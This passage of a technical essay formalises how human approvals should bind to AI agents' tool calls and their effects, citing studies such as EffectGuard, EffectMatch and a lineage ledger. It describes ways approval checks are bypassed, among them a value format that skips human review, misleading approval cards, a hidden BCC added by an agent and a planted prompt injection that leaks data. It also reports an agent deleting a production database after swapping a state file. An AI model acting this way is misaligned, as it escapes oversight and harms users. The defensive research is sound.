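| Framework | What connects the approval to the call | What happens at execution |
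|---|---|---|
| LangChain, human-in-the-loop middleware | The position of the call in the list of pending calls | No new check of the approval policy or outside data |
| OpenHands SDK | One confirmation releases every pending action | No new check of the approval policy or outside data |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments | The software looks up the decision for that identifier and fingerprint |

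If two payments are pending and Ana approves the first and rejects the second, matching her answers by position gives the right result as long as the list's contents and order haven't changed when the software applies them. Her first answer is recorded only as "approve" in first position, so the software has to get the payee and amount from the list. OpenHands also relies on the pending actions staying unchanged after the user confirms them. The OpenAI design is closest to the formula, with the identifier serving as k and the fingerprint as a.

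Santos-Grueiro adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file, according to its documentation. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not specify what a one-time approval covers. A separate audit in *Approve What, Exactly?* measured how eight agent runtimes tie an approval to the call that runs. In four, other parts of the software or the stored history could change what ran after the approval.

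Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about flaws in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the effect that the product executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other 5, the approval stayed valid after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a policy. He set the selection rules before reading the advisories and left out four more cases as open to dispute. A language-model agent that applied the same rules matched 18 of 21 decisions about what to include. But 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the split between 12 and 5 may not hold for other products, and Santos-Grueiro does not offer the count as an estimate of how often approvals fail.

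The 12 cases are useful for deciding what a canonical form should contain. Going by the short description of each, the approval and the execution differed in the command's arguments in four cases, in the program that ran in two and in the machine it ran on in two. The remaining four involved the working directory, the environment settings, the version of a plugin and the folder the user had trusted. For shell commands, hashing only the command's text is therefore not enough. A command to delete the folder "build" is a different action in another directory or on another machine, so the canonical form should include both the directory and the machine. Even a complete description of the call may not reveal everything the call changes.

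### Approving a set of actions in advance

Confirming every call separately is laborious, so many products let a person approve a whole class of actions in advance. Such a standing rule is a confirmation of a set of actions. Write P for the set, which the software usually stores as a pattern. The confirmation covers an action a if a belongs to P, written a ∈ P. The binding clause becomes

G ∀a (act(a) → O ∃P (confirm(P) ∧ a ∈ P))

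Approving a single payment is the special case in which P has one member. How much the clause excludes now depends on the pattern.

| Approved pattern P | pay(S17, 480) | pay(S17, 4800) | pay(S22, 9000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to S17 | covered | blocked | blocked |
| Up to 500 euros to S17 | covered | blocked | blocked |
| Any amount to S17 | covered | covered | blocked |
| Any payment | covered | covered | covered |

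Under the last pattern, a ∈ P is true for every payment, so the clause no longer distinguishes between payments. If P contains every action of every tool, the monitor still checks the binding each time, but every action passes, so the formula is equivalent to the naive rule.

Payment law has both narrow and broad standing rules. Under Article 14 of the Delegated Regulation, a payer authenticates when setting up a series of payments with the same amount and payee, and the provider may then skip strong authentication for the later ones. Under Article 13, the provider may also skip it for payments of any amount to a payee on the payer's list of trusted beneficiaries. Creating or changing the list requires strong authentication, which prevents someone from quietly widening P.

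*Approve What, Exactly?* sets a stricter condition for standing approvals. Every argument must match what the user approved, except for fields that the signed approval explicitly leaves open within a bound. The approval must also have a maximum number of uses and an expiry. "Up to 500 euros to S17" could meet this condition, but "any amount to S17" could not. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "Allow Always" rule only if the software derives an approval for each exact action from a recorded scope that covers the operation's full input. In four of his 12 cases without an intervening change, the vendor's fix made a stored approval more specific, for example by keeping the command's arguments or its directory.

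Software that matches patterns needs a canonical form too. In Inspect, a pattern need not list every argument, so one that lists only the payee matches any amount. The tool name "bash" also matches "bash_session". Inspect compares numbers as text, so 10 does not match 10.0. Suppose a policy sends payments with priority 10 to a person and approves all others automatically. For agents that run their own tool loop, Inspect does not convert the arguments first, so a payment marked priority 10.0 would be approved without the person seeing it. With exact approvals, a difference in how a value is written usually causes an unnecessary refusal, but under this policy it bypasses the human check.

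Many Claude Code users have approved very broad patterns. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or starts further commands, so a rule that permits every command beginning with "python" doesn't limit what the program does.

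The post does not specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had one that covers almost anything; if they are shares of rule-writers, about half did. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had also turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash. Anthropic published these figures to support a switch from prompts to an automatic check, which ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is on. For users who grant permission this broadly, a log could satisfy the binding clause at every command and still contain hardly any decisions about particular commands.

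### Matching the screen to the hash

The hash ties the confirmation to an action in the software, but Ana decides based on what she sees on the screen. If the screen misdescribes the action, a correct hash binds her approval to something she did not mean to approve. The hash check will still pass, because the bound action and the executed action are the same. The binding clause must therefore also require that the action shown on the screen be the one the software hashes.

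*Approve What, Exactly?* divides this condition into two parts. First, trusted code must compute everything on the approval card, except one box marked as the agent's own explanation, from the same descriptor that it hashes. Second, different descriptors must produce different cards, which rules out cards that omit a field. If Ana's card shows the payee and the amount but not the account to debit, payments from the main account and the payroll account look identical to her, even though their hashes differ.

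A signature does not remove this problem. When Ana approves with a passkey, a signing key on her phone, the phone signs a hash as the challenge without displaying what the hash stands for. The signature proves that her key signed the hash, but she still relies on the page that drew the card to show her the right payment.

In one example from the same paper, a user asks an agent to e-mail a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The researchers had 15 language models act as approvers. All 15 approved the request when the card contained only the agent's description, which omitted the copy, but they all refused when trusted code generated the card from the call and listed both recipients. The test did not include human approvers, who may overlook a second recipient even when the card is correct.

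The payment Regulation imposes a version of this condition by requiring providers to protect the integrity of the information displayed to the payer. Inspect covers part of it. Developers can write custom views of a call, and if a view fails with an error, Inspect rejects the call instead of showing the approver a substitute. It does not catch a view that works but leaves something out. UK AISI's sample view for shell commands prints only the command, so a tool with a second important argument would need a fuller view.

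The formula could express the condition by requiring another event, shown(k, a), before the confirmation. It is simpler to require the software that records approvals to write confirm(ana, k1, a) only if it generated Ana's screen from a. Both versions depend on that software being correct, because the monitor reads only the trace, not the screen.

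## Approving the effect instead of the call

A matching hash does not protect Ana if a colleague changes the bank account on file for S17 after she approves pay(S17, 480). The call contains only the supplier's number, and the payment tool looks up the account when it runs. The money therefore goes to the new account even though no argument has changed.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this problem stale consent. It names five causes, which the table illustrates with requests Ana's agent might make.

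| Cause | Approved call | What can change before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | E-mail the report to "finance-team" | Someone joins the list |
| Query | Delete all invoices marked "duplicate" | Someone marks ten more invoices |
| Late default | Pay S17 480 euros | An administrator picks another account to debit |
| Pointer | Send the auditor "latest.pdf" | A new file gets that name |
| Other changes in the data | Refund what customer 12 has overpaid | The customer pays again by mistake |

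A person can also be wrong about the current state. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database with years of course data while Claude Code was updating a website for him. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev writes that he let the agent run "terraform destroy" because he believed it would remove only newly created resources. He had not noticed that the agent had replaced the state file with an older one. The command deleted the whole production system.

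According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Claude Code's skip-permissions mode also contributed to the incident, so this was not a failure of a recorded approval. But Grigorev would have learned little from a prompt showing the exact command, because "terraform destroy" is the same whether the state file lists three test servers or the production database.

### Effects as sets of changes

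Write eff(a) for the set of changes that action a makes if the system executes it in the current state. A confirmation now covers a set of changes E instead of a call:

G ∀a (act(a) → ∃E (eff(a) ⊆ E ∧ O confirm(E)))

The symbol ⊆ means "lies within". Whatever the action changes must lie within a set of changes that an entitled person has approved.

Suppose Ana approves the e-mail to "finance-team" while the list contains Ana, Ben and Chloe. The approved effect E is that these three people receive the report.

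| Call at execution | Who receives the report | Same call text | Within the approved effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| To "finance-team" | Ana, Ben, Chloe | yes | yes |
| To "finance-team" | Ana, Ben | yes | yes |
| To "finance-team" | Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dario | yes | no |
| To "finance-team" | Ana, Ben, Dario | yes | no |
| To the three addresses | Ana, Ben, Chloe | no | yes |

If Dario replaces Chloe, there are still three recipients, so a monitor that only counted them would miss the change. In the last row, the agent writes out the addresses instead of using the list's name. A hash comparison would reject this call even though its effect is exactly what Ana approved.

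The position of eff(a) in the formula matters, as it did for entitled(u, a). It is outside O, so the monitor evaluates it when the e-mail goes out. If it were inside O, the monitor would evaluate it at the time of the confirmation, when the list still had its three original members, and the e-mail to Dario would pass.

The condition allows an action to do less than the person approved. This is harmless if Chloe has left the list. But if Ana approves cancelling one flight and booking another, the condition also allows an action that only cancels the first, which leaves her with no flight. Actions whose parts belong together need the stricter condition eff(a) = E.

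Both versions are harder to enforce than the earlier clauses, which depended only on events before the action. The monitor's decision now depends on what the action will change, so software has to work out the effect before it becomes permanent.

### A dry run before approval and a check before execution

EffectGuard, the system in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, wraps around an agent and works with any model. It first does a dry run to find out what a call would change, without changing anything. The person then approves that result, such as the three addresses behind "finance-team". Immediately before the call runs, EffectGuard checks again that its effect would still be within what the person approved.

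The paper tests this on 1,377 valid tool-call proposals from language models in four controlled environments, each with four interface designs. Interfaces that accept changeable references, such as list names or queries, gave substantially more opportunities for stale consent than interfaces that require concrete values.

| What the approval covers | Unsafe broader effects | Other results |
|---|---|---|
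| The tool, the session or the exact arguments | in 7.8% of proposals | – |
| The arguments after looking up what they refer to | some, with pointers and late defaults | applicable to only 49.0% of cases |
| A locked snapshot of the data | none | also blocked harmless cases |
| The effect, checked again before execution | none | blocked no harmless cases |

The 7.8% is about 107 proposals. Approving exact arguments did no better than approving the whole tool, presumably because the arguments in these cases stayed the same. Looking up the references first would turn "finance-team" into three addresses, and the paper calls this strong protection where it is possible. It would not help with pay(S17, 480), because S17 is already a concrete value and the account behind it can still change.

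Snapshot locking prevented every unsafe effect, but it also blocked actions whose effect had not become broader. For example, Ana would have to approve the e-mail again because Chloe had left the list. Sankar and colleagues' LeanGuard monitor is less sensitive to changes because it ties a confirmation to a revision that covers only the data the authorization depends on.

The 7.8% depends on how often the data changed in these test environments, so it does not estimate how often approvals fail in practice. EffectGuard's perfect score applies to environments where a dry run was available. More generally, tools can be designed to leave less for a dry run to reveal. If a payment tool takes the bank account itself as an argument, for example, an ordinary hash protects the account too.

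A change can still arrive between the last check and the write, unless the system performs both as one operation.

### Checking the outcome before it becomes permanent

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, avoid the dry run. Their system, EffectMatch, executes the call, inspects the result and only then decides whether to keep it. In their main example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else. EffectMatch then proceeds as follows:

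1. It turns the approved list of changes into a right to one execution, tied to the approver and the current state of the data.
2. It marks this right as used before the call can change anything. If the system crashes afterwards, the right stays used.
3. It runs the agent's command inside an open database transaction, which it can still undo.
4. It collects every change that the command caused, including indirect ones.
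5. It commits the transaction if the changes equal the approved list, and otherwise undoes all of them.
6. It saves the verdict, so that later tasks don't treat a rejected update as a success.

In the example, the database contains a trigger, a small program that runs automatically when certain data change. The command updates the right invoice and reports success, but the trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved. The comparison finds two changes where the application approved one, so EffectMatch undoes both.

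The comparison returns "exact" if the observed changes match the approved list, "diverged" if they differ from it, and "indeterminate" if the system can't establish that it has seen every change. Repetitions count, so two identical notifications do not match an approval for one.

In another example, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled in an order. The phone has arrived, but the phone case has not shipped. The approved outcome cancels the case, refunds 35 to the original payment methods and leaves the phone alone. EffectMatch rejected an altered result that refunded 36. A call containing only "cancel order" specifies neither the refund nor the exception for the phone.

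For the main tests, the researchers took database tasks and simulated business tasks from public benchmarks and introduced faults. Some faults changed the result of a call without changing the call itself, while others omitted or repeated a call. The researchers ran each combination of task and fault three times.

| Test | Wrong results saved without the check | Wrong results saved with EffectMatch | Correct runs preserved by EffectMatch |
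|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 9 of 9 |
| 12 business tasks | 117 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 36 of 36 |
| 206 business tasks, one call omitted | 354 of 354 | 0 of 354 | 618 of 618 |
| 206 business tasks, one call repeated | 138 of 138 | 0 of 138 | 618 of 618 |

On the database tasks, the researchers also tried an AgentSpec rule that checked which tables a command explicitly changes. It caught all nine unapproved writes in a separate test where the writes were in the command, but none of the 27 faults that left the command unchanged. On the twelve business tasks, undoing the work whenever a tool reported an error caught none of the 117 wrong results, because the faults did not cause errors, and it discarded twelve correct results.

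On the twelve business tasks, 36 runs included a repeated call. In 27 of them, the final data still matched the approval, and EffectMatch accepted those runs.

The checks add little delay, with a median of about one millisecond across 18 simulated tasks. For a PostgreSQL operation with five changes, verifying that no change could escape observation raised the median from 13 to 29 milliseconds. In 108 runs with live models, the agents always reached the approved result, so these runs tested only whether EffectMatch interferes with correct work. It initially failed to save 3 of 54 correct results, all with one agent setup. These three succeeded when rerun after a fix to the way tasks finish. A correct result can still differ from the approved list in details, so for the shopping tasks the comparison had to ignore the identifiers the shop assigns to new cart items.

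These results are strong evidence that software can enforce a list of approved changes once it has one, but weaker evidence about where the list would come from. For the first two rows of the table, the researchers wrote specifications by hand and calculated the approved outcomes from them. For the 206 tasks, they used the saved result of an earlier correct run. No one took Ana's role in either case. In one database task, the detailed instructions imply that a company should end up with nine employees, but the last sentence says ten. To write the list, the researchers had to choose one number before the agent started. Someone approving only the database command might not have noticed the conflict.

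### Tools without a dry run and effects that appear later

EffectMatch can undo a wrong result only if it can hold the changes back, which databases allow but many other services do not. An e-mail sent to the wrong person, for example, is hard to reverse. If EffectMatch has sole control of access to a remote service, it builds the request from the approved list and reads the result afterwards. With less control, it can only constrain the request and examine any evidence the service provides. In a GitHub test where the researchers separately changed an issue's title, EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 40 runs and stopped the dependent work, but the wrong titles remained.

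Where a dry run is impossible, software can try to predict the effect. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this for coding agents in *Agent Approval Laundering*. In one of their cases, an agent asked for approval to install a project's packages. The approval record contained the exact command, but the installation also ran a script from the project and wrote files. This case is harmless because most developers would expect an installation to write files, but the same command might run a quite different script in another project.

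Their condition for a valid approval is stricter than the formula above, which checks only the run that actually happens. Every run that could follow from the approved call, given the starting state and the scripts it uses, must have its effects within the approved record. The stricter condition suits a decision made before execution because the approver can't know in advance which run will happen.

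Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the agents' commands then did. In 40 of them, the explicit fields omitted at least one effect. Adding general knowledge about each command reduced this to 17, and adding the project's configuration files reduced it to 13. In a separate test on 17 tasks, they predicted the effects before execution. On average, the predictions included 92.6% of the effects that occurred, and 94.1% of the predicted effects occurred. Adding the predictions to the approval records reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3.

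These effects are broad classes such as "writes files" or "uses the network", so the approver cannot learn from a correct prediction which files will change. An overly broad prediction also satisfies the condition. If the record lists every class, no run can exceed it, and the approval becomes a standing rule that allows anything.

Better judgment cannot make up for information the approver doesn't have. Zhang, Xia and colleagues prove that if two runs look identical when the approver decides but require different decisions, no rule using only that information can guarantee the right decision for both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this limit with 38 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run was clean and the other had a hidden extra effect, but the information available before execution was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as approver, allowed both runs in 8 pairs and blocked both in the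 other 30, so it was right about 38 of the 76 runs. Checking the results after execution classified all 76 correctly.

Other effects appear only later or in another system. Suppose the payment to S17 takes the firm's account below zero and the bank charges a fee overnight. The fee would not appear in a dry run in the firm's payment system or in the data that a monitor reads right after the payment. EffectMatch handles part of this problem by fixing in advance which tables and channels it observes. In PostgreSQL, it does not start if it finds a route for changes that it can neither observe nor block. This keeps the verdict "exact" reliable within the observed area, but that area must be small enough for someone to register everything in it.

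Even a complete and correct list may be too long to read. One of the database tasks imports 200 customers, so Ana would have to approve 200 rows with all their fields, where the call itself might be a single line. A summary such as "adds 200 customers, changes nothing else" is readable, but then she has approved only the summary. EffectMatch can compare at that level by counting the changes in each table. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that such counts cannot distinguish two imports that differ only in a customer's name. A shorter list therefore lets the monitor accept more outcomes that the approver didn't see.

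### Harm that builds up over several permitted steps

Even a perfect list of each action's effects can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Ana may approve invoices of up to 1,000 euros. If the agent splits a 9,000-euro payment to S22 into nine payments of 1,000, each one is within her authority and has exactly the effect she approves, but together they exceed her limit, and no single request shows the total.

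*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases cumulative violations. In its example, an agent has to check a firm's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to share "summary totals only" with an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the request breaks the user's restriction only because of where the file's contents came from.

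Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, therefore tracks lineage, a record of which data went into which file. Write L(z) for everything from which file z may derive. If the agent reads inputs z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the ledger requires

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where ∪ combines the sets and ⊇ means "contains". The new file inherits the whole ancestry of its inputs, even if the agent copied only part of them. This is cautious, but ancestry alone would not be enough in the example. A file of correct totals also derives from the raw rows, so the ledger has to evaluate how the agent produced the file as well.

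The ledger updates its state after each event, using only the previous state and the new event. It can therefore check a proposed action as the run proceeds, just as a monitor does with the operator O. For each action, it combines the recorded history with the action's expected effect, compares the result with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the lineage needed to judge the action is incomplete.
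- Violation, if the combined effect breaks the policy.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

Hossain and colleagues used a gate that blocks both unknown and violating actions. The distinction still helps a person reviewing a blocked action, because missing evidence calls for a different response than a detected breach.

They tested the ledger on 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching harmless ones, with two small open models as agents. No person reviewed the actions in this test. Each agent had 120 attack runs and 120 harmless runs, both with and without the gate.

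| Agent | Gate | Attack runs with a forbidden effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | off | 52 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | on | 6 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 58 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 7 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

A separate test measured detection directly. The ledger flagged 38 of 40 violations evident from the call itself and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It found 48 of the 80 without the links between files, and 16 without any record of earlier steps. When the researchers removed the comparison between actions and the user's own restriction, the ledger found only 30 cumulative violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 among 120 harmless actions.

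The test cases were scripted variants of the same 24 attack scenarios, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The ledger also depends on a complete record of what the tools did. When part of the record was missing, it detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell to 76.7%, because the gate blocks unknown actions. In Ana's firm, a single spreadsheet program that does not log what it copies could prevent the ledger from assessing any file that program handled.

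## Time limits and single use

The rule so far does not limit when or how often the agent may make a payment that has exactly the effect Ana approved. Her approval of 3 November still permits a payment on 4 December, and one approval permits ten payments.

A freshness window is the longest time allowed between a confirmation and the action it permits. In the formula, it is an interval attached to the operator O:

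G ∀a (act(a) → O[0,d] confirm(a))

O[0,d] φ is true at a position in the trace if φ holds there or at an earlier position whose timestamp is at most d older. Logics with such intervals are called metric temporal logics. If Ana approves effects instead of calls, the same interval can be added to O confirm(E), giving O[0,d] confirm(E).

### An approval at most ten days old

The classic example comes from Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic*. An accountant may publish a business report only if the accountant's manager approved it at most ten days before. In the notation used here, their formula is

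G ∀e ∀f (publish(e, f) → acc(e) ∧ O[0,11) ∃m (mgr(m, e) ∧ approve(m, f)))

for employee e, report f and manager m. The round bracket excludes 11, so with timestamps in whole days the interval covers ages from 0 to 10.

Being someone's manager lasts over time, while an approval happens at one moment. The formula therefore uses the operator S to build mgr(m, e) from two events, the start and end of the role. It holds if m became e's manager and that role has not ended since. As with entitled(u, a), a condition's position relative to O determines the date on which it must hold, so m must be the manager on the day of the approval, and e must be an accountant on the day of publication.

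The monitor keeps a table of approvals with their ages and updates it at every event:

1. Add the time since the previous event to every age in the table.
2. Delete each approval whose age has reached 11 days.
3. Add any new approval with age 0.
4. If the event is a publication, look for that employee and report in the table, and report a violation if they are missing.

Basin and colleagues measured this on synthetic data, using a 1.4 GHz computer. The average time per update rose from 14.1 to 39.4 milliseconds as the number of events in the window grew from about 110 to about 550. These delays would add little to the time a payment spends waiting for a person.

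With d = 5 minutes, Ana's payment works as follows.

| Time | Event | Table after the update | O[0,5] confirm(a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | confirm(a) | a, age 0 | true | – |
| 10:03 | act(a) | a, age 3 | true | allowed |
| 10:07 | act(a) | empty | false | blocked |

MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used on agent runs, measures d in seconds by default (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017, *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*), so an interval of [0,5] would give Ana's agent five seconds. The five-minute window is written [0,5m].

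An interval can also start above zero. In a banking rule from the same paper as the report example, an employee must authorize a large transaction at least 2 and at most 20 days before it runs. Making an agent wait at least one minute after Ana confirms an action would give her time to notice a mistake and withdraw her confirmation.

### Which clock, and from which moment

The two timestamps may come from different machines. Suppose Ana's phone timestamps the confirmation, the payment gateway timestamps the payment, and the phone's clock is two minutes fast. If Ana confirms at 10:00, the phone records 10:02.

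| Payment | Real age of the approval | Computed age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | 1 minute | −1 minute | refused, although fresh |
| 10:04 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | allowed |
| 10:06 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | allowed, although too old |

The negative age also violates an assumption of the monitoring method. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) requires timestamps that never decrease along the trace. Sorting this log by timestamp would put the 10:01 payment before its confirmation.

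If each clock can be wrong by up to ε, the computed age can be too low by up to 2ε. To guarantee a real age of at most d, the monitor should accept computed ages only up to d − 2ε. With clocks accurate to 30 seconds and the five-minute limit, it should accept computed ages up to four minutes.

A single clock avoids the problem, because the gateway can timestamp both the confirmation when it arrives and the payment when it is about to run. But if Ana taps "approve" at 10:00 in a basement without reception and her phone delivers the answer at 10:20, the gateway records the approval as given at 10:20. It can limit this error by also recording when it sent the request, since she cannot have answered before then.

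*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitoring method for channels that delay or lose messages. A gateway that can block payments has an easier task than a monitor that only reports violations, because it can treat a confirmation that has not arrived as absent and make the payment wait.

Coarse clocks cause a smaller error. If the log records only hours and minutes, a confirmation at 10:00:00 and a payment at 10:05:59 appear to be five minutes apart, so the payment passes even though the confirmation is almost six minutes old. MonPoly can still order two events that share a timestamp, but it also accepts logs that group them at one position, where they have no order. Since O includes the current position, a payment grouped with its confirmation would satisfy the rule even if the payment ran first.

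The window also needs a starting point. Suppose the request appears on Ana's screen at 10:00, she goes to lunch, and she approves it at 10:50. If the window starts when she approves, a payment at 10:51 is allowed because the approval is one minute old, even though the invoice data she relied on are 51 minutes old. Starting the window when the request appears would fix this, but careful reading would then use up some of the window. If Ana spent four of the five minutes checking the invoice, the agent would have one minute left to pay.

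Two windows avoid both problems. If the software logs an event shown(a) when it displays the request, the rule can be

G ∀a (act(a) → O[0,d] (confirm(a) ∧ O[0,w] shown(a)))

Ana then has time w to answer, and the agent has time d to pay after her answer. With w = 10 minutes and d = 5 minutes, the displayed data are at most 15 minutes old when the agent pays.

Abadi and Needham, in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, advise designers to be clear about what the times in a message mean. In Kerberos, a login protocol they discuss, the server's message contains a timestamp and a lifetime, and the client adds a separate timestamp of its own, which may be a few hours newer. An approval record can likewise have separate fields for when the request was displayed, when the person answered and when the answer arrived, so that an auditor can tell which of these events started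 the time limit.

### How long the window should be

A short window produces more prompts. If the agent needs eight minutes to collect delivery notes after Ana approves each payment, a five-minute window makes her approve every payment twice. The agent can avoid some of these prompts by asking only when the payment is otherwise ready. A long window lets the agent act on an approval after the facts behind it have changed.

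A simple model shows how to weigh the two. Let c be the cost of asking Ana again, L the loss if the agent pays under an outdated approval, and λ the rate at which relevant facts change. If changes arrive at a constant rate, an approval of age t is outdated with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Asking again is worthwhile once the expected loss L(1 − e^(−λt)) exceeds c. For small probabilities, this gives

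d ≈ c / (λL)

Suppose a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of Ana's time, and each hour a relevant fact changes for one in a thousand pending payments. If the whole amount is at risk, the window should be about an hour for 480 euros to S17 and about three minutes and twenty seconds for 9,000 euros to S22. A single window for all payments will therefore be too short for small ones or too long for large ones.

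In the model, Ana always notices the change when the agent asks again. If she notices only half of such changes, a prompt is half as useful and the best window is twice as long. The model also uses a constant rate of change, which can be wrong. If the firm imports new supplier data every midnight, an approval given at five in the afternoon is reliable until midnight and doubtful after that.

A time limit uses elapsed time as a proxy for change. The monitor allows the payment at 10:03 even if a colleague corrects the invoice at 10:01, and it blocks the payment at 10:07 even if nothing changes all week. No choice of d prevents both errors, so a rule also needs events that cancel a confirmation.

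### One confirmation, one payment

A time window limits the age of an approval but not the number of times the agent can use it. If Ana confirms the payment at 10:00, the agent can pay 480 euros to S17 at 10:03 and again at 10:04. Both payments match her approval and fall within five minutes of it. At one payment per second, the agent could send 144,000 euros before the window closed.

Abadi and Needham describe a related weakness in a protocol by Denning and Sacco. A sends B a signed key with a timestamp, but the signed part does not name B, so B can forward that part to C and pose as A until the timestamp expires. The expiry limits how long B can misuse the message, but does not limit the message to one use.

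Limiting the number of payments to the number of confirmations does not ensure that each confirmation is used only once, even if every payment must also come within five minutes after a confirmation. Suppose Ana confirmed a payment in November, but the agent never made it. She confirms it again on 4 December at 10:00, and the agent pays at 10:03 and 10:04. Both conditions are met, but the November confirmation had expired, so only one payment was allowed.

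A monitor can also miscount identical events. In one MonPoly example, each user may withdraw at most $10,000 within 30 days, and Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. The logic uses sets, which count identical entries once, so a plain sum would be $6,000. The rule therefore includes each event's position in the log to keep the two withdrawals distinct, and the total is correctly $12,000, which violates the limit.

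A unique identifier solves both problems. The system gives each request its own k, Ana's confirmation refers to it, and the first payment under k uses it up. With confirm(k, a) as short for "a person entitled to approve a confirms it under k", the clause is

G ∀k ∀a (act(k, a) → O[0,d] confirm(k, a) ∧ ¬Y O ∃b act(k, b))

The new part requires that no earlier event executed any action under k. Because O includes the present, without the operator Y the payment would count as its own earlier use, and the monitor would block everything. The variable b ensures that using k for some other action also counts as an earlier use.

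| Time | Event | Fresh confirmation under this k | Used before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | confirm(k1, a) | – | – | – |
| 10:03 | act(k1, a) | yes | no | allowed |
| 10:04 | act(k1, a) | yes | yes | blocked |
| 10:04 | act(k2, a) | no | no | blocked |

The identifiers must never repeat. If a restart resets the counter to k1, the monitor either blocks a new payment because of an old one or, if it has also lost its record of the old use, accepts an old confirmation for a new request.

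The monitor can delete its record of a used identifier k once k's confirmation has expired, provided nobody can confirm a second request under the same k. The clause, taken literally, requires the monitor to keep every record forever, but the time window makes this unnecessary. The first use of k must come after its confirmation, so if the confirmation is still fresh, that use is recent too. If several services check the same identifier, they must also prevent two of them from finding it unused at the same moment.

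### What authentication protocols require

Security protocol researchers separated these requirements before language-model agents existed. Lowe's *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) orders the guarantees one party can have about another after a protocol run. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2023) restates them as formulas. In these formulas, the event Commit marks one party completing its run, and the event Running marks the other party's part in it. For an approval, Commit corresponds to the gateway executing the payment and Running to Ana's confirmation.

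| Guarantee | What it would mean for Ana's payment |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | Ana has confirmed something at some point |
| Weak agreement | She has confirmed something for this gateway |
| Non-injective agreement | She has confirmed this payment for this gateway |
| Injective agreement | Each payment also has a confirmation of its own |
| Recent injective agreement | She also confirmed after the gateway asked |

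Aliveness is close to the naive rule, non-injective agreement adds the binding, and injective agreement adds single use. In the manual for the protocol checker Casper, Lowe, Broadfoot and colleagues (2009) write that under injective agreement, each run of one party "corresponds to a unique run" of the other.

The formula for injective agreement forbids a second Commit with the same data anywhere in the trace. If the data were only the payee and the amount, the firm could never pay 480 euros to S17 again, even for a new invoice. The data must therefore include a value unique to the run, such as k.

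This formula does not require Running to come before Commit, but a monitor needs that condition. Wilson and colleagues show that a protocol does not need it. Their argument is that an attacker could cut off all messages after Commit, so a protocol that satisfies the formula in every possible trace cannot depend on a later Running. But a monitor checks only one trace, in which Ana might confirm a minute after the payment, so its rule needs the backward-looking operator O.

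Recentness is a separate requirement because an attacker may obtain a confirmation before the gateway requests it. Suppose requests are numbered consecutively and the next will be number 57. An attacker who can put a request on Ana's screen gets her to approve a payment of 480 euros to S17 under that number. When the gateway reaches number 57, the attacker already has her approval. Each payment still has its own confirmation, but Ana gave this one in response to the attacker's request rather than the gateway's. Protocol researchers call this a preplay attack.

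Wilson and colleagues add an event Start, which marks the beginning of the run, and require the order Start, Running, Commit. They also prove that injective agreement implies its recent form when identifiers are unpredictable. If every run starts with a random value that has appeared in no earlier event, Ana's confirmation of that value must come after the start. Applying O[0,d] to "confirm(k, a) ∧ O request(k, a)" instead of confirm(k, a) alone makes the order explicit in the payment clause.

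This meaning of "recent" involves no clock. If the gateway asks on Monday, Ana answers on Wednesday and the agent pays on Friday, the events are still in the correct order. A random k therefore does not replace the freshness window.

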